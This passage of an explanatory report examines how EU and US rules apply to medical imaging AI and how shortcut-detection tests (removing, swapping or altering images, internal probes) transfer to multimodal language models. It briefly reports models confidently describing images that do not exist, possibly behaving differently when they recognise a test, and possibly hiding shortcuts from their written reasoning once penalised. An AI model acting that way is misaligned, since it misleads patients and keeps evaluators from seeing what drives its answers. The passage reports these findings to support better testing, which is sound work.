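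The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. National governments had not reached a common position by June, and they and Parliament still have to agree on a text. Until they do, imaging software remains in Section A, and the high-risk duties are due in August 2028.

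### Would anyone have had to test for ink?

The 1993 directive still applied when the Heidelberg dermatologists tested Moleanalyzer pro on inked moles in 2018. It required the device to perform as intended, the manufacturer to reduce risks, and the software to be validated, but it did not clearly require a test with ink. Dermatologists draw on skin every day, so a thorough risk analysis might have included ink. However, no published study had yet shown that ink misled this product, and a notified body could easily have accepted a file that left out ink.

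The present regulation would make a stronger case, mostly because of what it would have required after Winkler and colleagues published their results in 2019. A manufacturer monitoring the specialist literature would have had to consider those results, then determine whether a safer design was possible before relying on a warning. It could hardly have done that, or shown that a new version had solved the problem, without testing the product on inked skin.

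FotoFinder now instructs doctors in its manual not to use the score near markings. The company can therefore argue that inked moles are outside the intended use, so its accuracy figures needn't include them. But the regulation also covers foreseeable misuse, and FotoFinder lists scoring an image with a visible tattoo as an example. Scoring an inked mole is at least as foreseeable in a clinic. The company has to estimate the risk from such misuse, and testing the score on such images is the obvious way to do it, though an assessor might accept the warning as enough.

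The case is stronger for scale bars than for ink because the manual doesn't list scale bars as a contraindication. Pictures with scale bars therefore appear to be within the intended use, where the product must be sufficiently accurate. A notified body that knew of the group's 2021 study of scale bars would have good grounds to ask for results on the scale bars that customers use.

Under the AI Act, the maker of a new melanoma product would have to examine its training images for bias that could harm patients. A sensible check would be to count how many melanomas and how many benign moles have ink around them. Article 15 would also support testing the finished model on inked skin, since a mark beside the mole is a plausible inconsistency in the environment. The Act also requires instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances affecting accuracy. After the Heidelberg studies, a company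 that ignored ink would struggle to defend its technical documentation.

The Act would not have mentioned ink, so someone who had never heard of the ink problem could still miss it. The Heidelberg test needed little more than a surgical marker and a camera, so a standard for skin software could require every manufacturer to run it.

### What buyers and researchers can see

A German hospital that wants to know whether a pneumothorax detector works on patients without chest drains will find few public documents. Manufacturers of class III devices must write a summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body checks and the EU publishes in its device database, EUDAMED. Software in classes IIa and IIb needs no such summary. EUDAMED can show that a product has a certificate and which notified body issued it, but not the test results behind the certificate. The AI Act's database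 won't provide those results either, because the Act requires registration for standalone high-risk uses, not for medical devices.

An American hospital can look up the FDA's public summary of a product. Most summaries omit important details, but the one on OsteoDetect reported the extra false alarms after surgery. If a notified body had assessed the product in class IIa or IIb, no one would have had to publish those figures.

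For most European products, the public evidence is whatever researchers and companies choose to publish. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked radiology products and found none for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers in total, about half of which had no vendor authors or funding. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence on anything beyond accuracy, such as effects on doctors' decisions or on patients. A 2025 follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues found that disclosure had improved, with peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products.

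In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products against a list of questions on transparency. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The main gaps included information about training data and the products' limitations, both of which a buyer would need to judge whether a model might depend on a particular hospital's equipment. The sample is small, and companies may have given their notified bodies much more information than they published.

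One advantage of European law for the public is that a manufacturer with a website must publish its safety and performance information there and keep it up to date. This can include the instructions for use. From August 2028, the instructions for a high-risk device must also state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. If companies combine the two sets of instructions, as the guidance allows, outsiders could read those figures without requesting them. Separate results for patients with and without chest drains would appear only if the company considered those groups worth reporting.

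## Applying the same tests to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single stated use. Many accept images as well as text, so anyone can upload a chest X-ray and ask what is wrong with the patient. Five tests from the imaging cases have rough equivalents for these models.

### Removing the image

In the pneumonia study, a score based only on the hospital, not the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.86. The equivalent test for a multimodal model is to ask the question without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) with six models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question combines a short case description with at least one image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, with and without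 the images.

| Model | JAMA (1,141 questions) | NEJM (743 questions) | NEJM questions that need the image (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

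Most of the JAMA scores barely fell, but that isn't necessarily a fault in the models. A case description may include the patient's age, symptoms and blood results, and a good doctor could often name the disease from those. A symptom such as a cough is a legitimate clue to pneumonia, unlike the hospital's typeface.

The last column is more worrying because clinicians had agreed that those 175 questions require the image. GPT-5 still answered 66 of them correctly without it, while guessing among five options would get about 35. It kept about 38% of the advantage over guessing that it had with the image. GPT-4o's low score of 3.4% is arguably the best result, because the model usually refused to answer.

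To find out how GPT-5 answered correctly without the image, the team replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced and no image, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing, even though the correct answer was still on the list. The original wrong options must have been helping. GPT-5 may have seen the published questions in training, or it may have exploited a habit of question writers, such as making wrong answers resemble the right one.

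In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. The model's result is a closer match to the hospital-only score because it was trained specifically to answer without images. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently gives away many of the answers. A company could train a multimodal model on the same public questions and report a record score even if the model ignored the X-rays.

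*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training allows this:

Loss of the best model that ignores the image − loss of the best model = information the image adds once the question is known

For example, suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. If the wording gives no clue, the image can add up to one bit of information, the amount needed to tell someone the result of a fair coin toss. If the wording makes one answer 90% likely, the image can add at most 0.47 bits, which cuts the largest possible reduction in loss by more than half.

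Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, and found that without images the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. Guessing inflates these percentages. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70% with images would still get about 50% by guessing without them, or 71% of its original score. The researchers also state that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro appears to be an exception on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, where it answered 32% of the questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

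Newer models have since replaced all of these. In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reported that for 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That figure is hard to interpret, because on questions with five options, at least one of five independent guessers would be right 67% of the time. The range across ten subject areas is more informative. Adding the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the area, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a model needs the image for a particular task.

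The wording of the test also affects scores. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower if they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than if they didn't mention the missing image. Developers often tell models to guess when looking for questions that don't need an image, so they probably overlook some.

Leaving the image out also imitates a failed upload. On 200 questions about images that didn't exist, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images 200 times in each of five medical fields. It named diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, far more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis.

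None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one, just as being able to identify the scanner from a hip X-ray didn't prove that the fracture model used that information.

### Filtering out questions the text can answer

The hip fracture team matched its test cases so that the patients' records no longer helped predict a fracture. The nearest equivalent is a filter that Asadi and colleagues call B-Clean. They ran three models without images, removed every question that any of them answered correctly, and compared the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after filtering.

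| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and the filter can explain this. Unlike a matched test set, where the confounders don't favour either answer, the filtered set has misleading wording because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text. If one of those models gave the same answers with the image as without it, it would score zero. The filtered scores therefore probably understate how well the models use images, while the original scores overstate it.

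The filter also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Luck could therefore account for a good part of the 74% to 77% of questions that the filter removed from the two medical benchmarks.

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. The team takes this as a sign that answers based on text had distorted the original rankings. But the changes were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428.

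A properly matched set would pair the same question with different images. If "Is there a pneumothorax?" accompanied 100 X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung, a model that used only the wording would score 50%. The researchers could then make chest drains equally common in both halves to test whether the model relies on them.

### Reading the answers

Oakden-Rayner found the chest drain problem by looking through X-rays that a model had got wrong. With a language model, an expert can also read the model's explanation of each answer. Gu and colleagues checked such explanations by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of things that weren't in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start and built its later steps on the mistake. The team gives examples of these patterns but does not say how common they were, so this evidence is much weaker than the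 image-removal scores.

Asking the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five percentage points.

A model's explanations may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model wrote explanations of X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Oakden-Rayner learned about the drains by looking at the X-rays themselves, and someone reviewing a language model could similarly look for what the failed questions have in common.

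Gu and colleagues had three clinicians rate each benchmark on ten scales, including how much visual detail it requires and whether the text alone is enough. The clinicians agreed fairly well (0.67 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged that the NEJM questions depend heavily on images and that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone. These judgments fit the drops in the first table. But the clinicians rated whole benchmarks, so their ratings can't be used to identify which questions a model fails.

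### Changing one input

The Heidelberg dermatologists photographed the same moles with and without surgical ink. This kind of paired test transfers best to general-purpose models, because anyone who can send a model a question can repeat the question with one detail changed.

Shuffling multiple-choice options is much like adding ink, since the correct answer stays the same. Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in the 175 questions that need the image. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 66 correct answers to 56, and o3 from 66 to 55. With images, GPT-5 rose from 116 to 124, while o4-mini fell from 103 to 97. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the totals, so a count of the answers that changed would be more useful.

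In its other paired test, the team kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues concluded that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of properly combining the image with the text. The scores also support a more favourable reading, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answer and scored close to zero on the swapped questions. All five must therefore have used the new image quite often. The team acknowledges that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. Counting how often each model kept its original answer would help separate these explanations,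 because a harder image should lead to varied mistakes.

### Searching inside the model

Researchers could identify which hospital an image came from using the internal features of pathology foundation models. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) searched the internal numbers of two open multimodal models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, for signs that an answer did not depend on the image.

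The team put each question to the model in five wordings, with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image suspect. If its answer without the image was that it couldn't tell, they labelled the answer with the image sound. For some questions, one wording produced a suspect answer and another a sound one. The team used these as matched pairs, with the same image and the same question in different words.

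A simple classifier trained on the internal numbers told suspect answers from sound ones 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the difference between the two answers in a pair reached 91.8% and 77.4%. An auditor with only one answer to check would get accuracy closer to the lower figures.

Even those figures may be too high, because the team tried three ways of labelling the answers and kept the one that worked best. The other two reduced accuracy substantially. The labels are also only a proxy, since a model can use the image properly and still reach the answer that the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not test whether the signal they found affects the answers, and leave that to later work.

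This test requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the developers of most leading models do not release. Outside researchers can run the other four tests with the same access customers have.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A test for shortcuts needs a definition of the task. A chest drain is a shortcut for software meant to find undiagnosed collapsed lungs, but a model should report on the drain if a nurse asks whether it is in the right place. Makers of imaging software settle this by stating an intended use. A general-purpose model may get both questions within a minute, so nobody can write one list of confounders for it or choose one representative group of patients.

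Undisclosed training data causes a different problem. Zech and colleagues could tell an internal test from an external one because they knew which hospitals had supplied the training images. The developers of leading general-purpose models rarely publish such details, and a public benchmark may well be in the training data. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmark. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) adds that developers may tune models to a particular benchmark in ways that worsen performance elsewhere. Without the training data, researchers also can't count how often a suspected clue accompanies an answer, and they would need such a count to establish why Moleanalyzer pro reacted to ink.

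A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes testing itself a confounder.

An auditor also cannot count on a model's written reasoning to mention a shortcut. When Asadi and colleagues left out the image, the models often described an image that fitted their answer instead of mentioning the clues they had used. Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can make this worse, because the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still using them, which would look like an improvement to anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone.

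### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes judging risk by both how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. In examples quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to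 hospital is high-risk, even though the software provides only information in both cases.

The FDA's discussion paper does not explain how much evidence a company would need at each point on the grid or how the grid relates to the existing device classes I to III, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

For review before sale, the FDA suggests a competency-based assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A generative model has too many possible inputs to test them all, just as a doctor can't be tested on every possible patient. The company would first test the product on benchmarks covering up to ten areas, including safety, clinical knowledge and performance in different groups of patients. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software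 in a hospital without showing staff the output, or by having clinicians assess its answers to real cases.

Some of the proposed benchmarks resemble the tests described above. The robustness benchmark includes paired tests that reword a question or reorder the inputs. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data. But none of the ten areas, as Innolitics lists them, specifically includes a test with the image removed. That would be a serious gap for software that interprets scans, because a model could pass many of the other tests using only the text.

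The FDA would assess the finished product as people will use it, not the foundation model on its own. This gives the agency an intended use to assess, but it leaves the device maker responsible for a model whose training data the maker may know nothing about. To address this, the FDA proposes a voluntary master file, in which the foundation model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as the sources of its training data. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

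The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for monitoring it more closely afterwards. Harrison.ai proposed a similar exchange, which the FDA rejected in April, but here the agency would still review each product. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade-off for some devices but that the agency has been reluctant to use it.

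The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, a product that includes a language model and received clearance in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI differently, since UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while fixed rules determine the medical advice.

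### Replies to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include both device makers and developers of foundation models, supported the two axes but asked for objective criteria for placing a product on them. It opposed broad claims that a model is "competent" and wanted companies to test each task the product is meant to perform. Testing each task is the better way to find shortcuts, because the image-removal results differ so much between subject areas that a general competence rating could hide a task on which the model ignores the image.

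Lenz argued that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse them. She also pointed out that the FDA does not explain how a company should set a pass mark for software whose answers vary.

Innolitics welcomed the idea of relying more on monitoring, since a test before sale covers only one version of a model at one point in time. The company sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in what the FDA decides. Its argument is strongest for models that change often and weaker for a shortcut present from the start, like the chest drain.

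Some legal experts questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

Patient advocates and academics wanted the FDA to look beyond products sold as medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots, which the FDA does not currently oversee, one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

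### European duties and outside auditors

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content and give certain information to companies that build products on the model. A European device maker is therefore entitled to some information that an American one would get only if the developer volunteered it. The published summary is still unlikely to reveal whether a particular benchmark question was in the training data.

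Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern large-scale harm, such as threats to public health or safety across the EU. A model that answers questions about X-rays from the wording of the questions might contribute to such harm if enough people relied on it, but a developer could reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't require testing for this behavior.

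An outside auditor could fill part of this gap, depending on how much access the developer allowed. An auditor with the model's weights and training data could run tests that outside researchers cannot, but an auditor who only checked whether the company followed its own procedures might never run the model.

### Should general-purpose models need approval before release?

Supporters of device-style review can point to an inconsistency in the current rules. A company that sells software to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays needs FDA authorisation and has to test for clinically relevant confounders. A chatbot may answer the same question about the same X-ray without this review, because its maker does not sell it for that purpose. The person asking may be a patient who cannot check the answer.

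The imaging cases, and the FDA's holds on detection and diagnosis software, also suggest that developers don't always find faults on their own. A reviewer could ask for a model's scores with the image removed, which are easy to produce, and refuse a product that did nearly as well without it. After release, a model can reach millions of people before anyone notices a fault.

The main argument against such review is that regulators would have no defined product to approve. The FDA judges a device against its intended use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses. Reviewers would have to choose a few, and their approval might give false confidence about the rest. They would also have to rely heavily on benchmarks, whose scores can be misleading. For example, GPT-5's score of 80.9% on the NEJM questions would have seemed like good evidence that it could interpret medical images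 if no one had looked more closely.

Review before release also suits products that stay the same for years. Developers update general-purpose models often, and a new version can rely on different shortcuts, so each approval would soon be out of date. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework, even one limited to medical devices, could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Its members would bear some of the costs of such a framework, but delay can also harm patients, particularly those without easy access to a doctor.

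The imaging cases are a reason to review specific uses instead of whole models. A company that advertises a chatbot as able to read X-rays has stated an intended use. Before the company offers that feature, a regulator could require test results with the image removed, with the image swapped and for patients without chest drains. This would not cover a patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot sold as a general assistant, but the developer could at least test whether the model asks for the image when the upload fails and declines to diagnose from scans it cannot reliably interpret.
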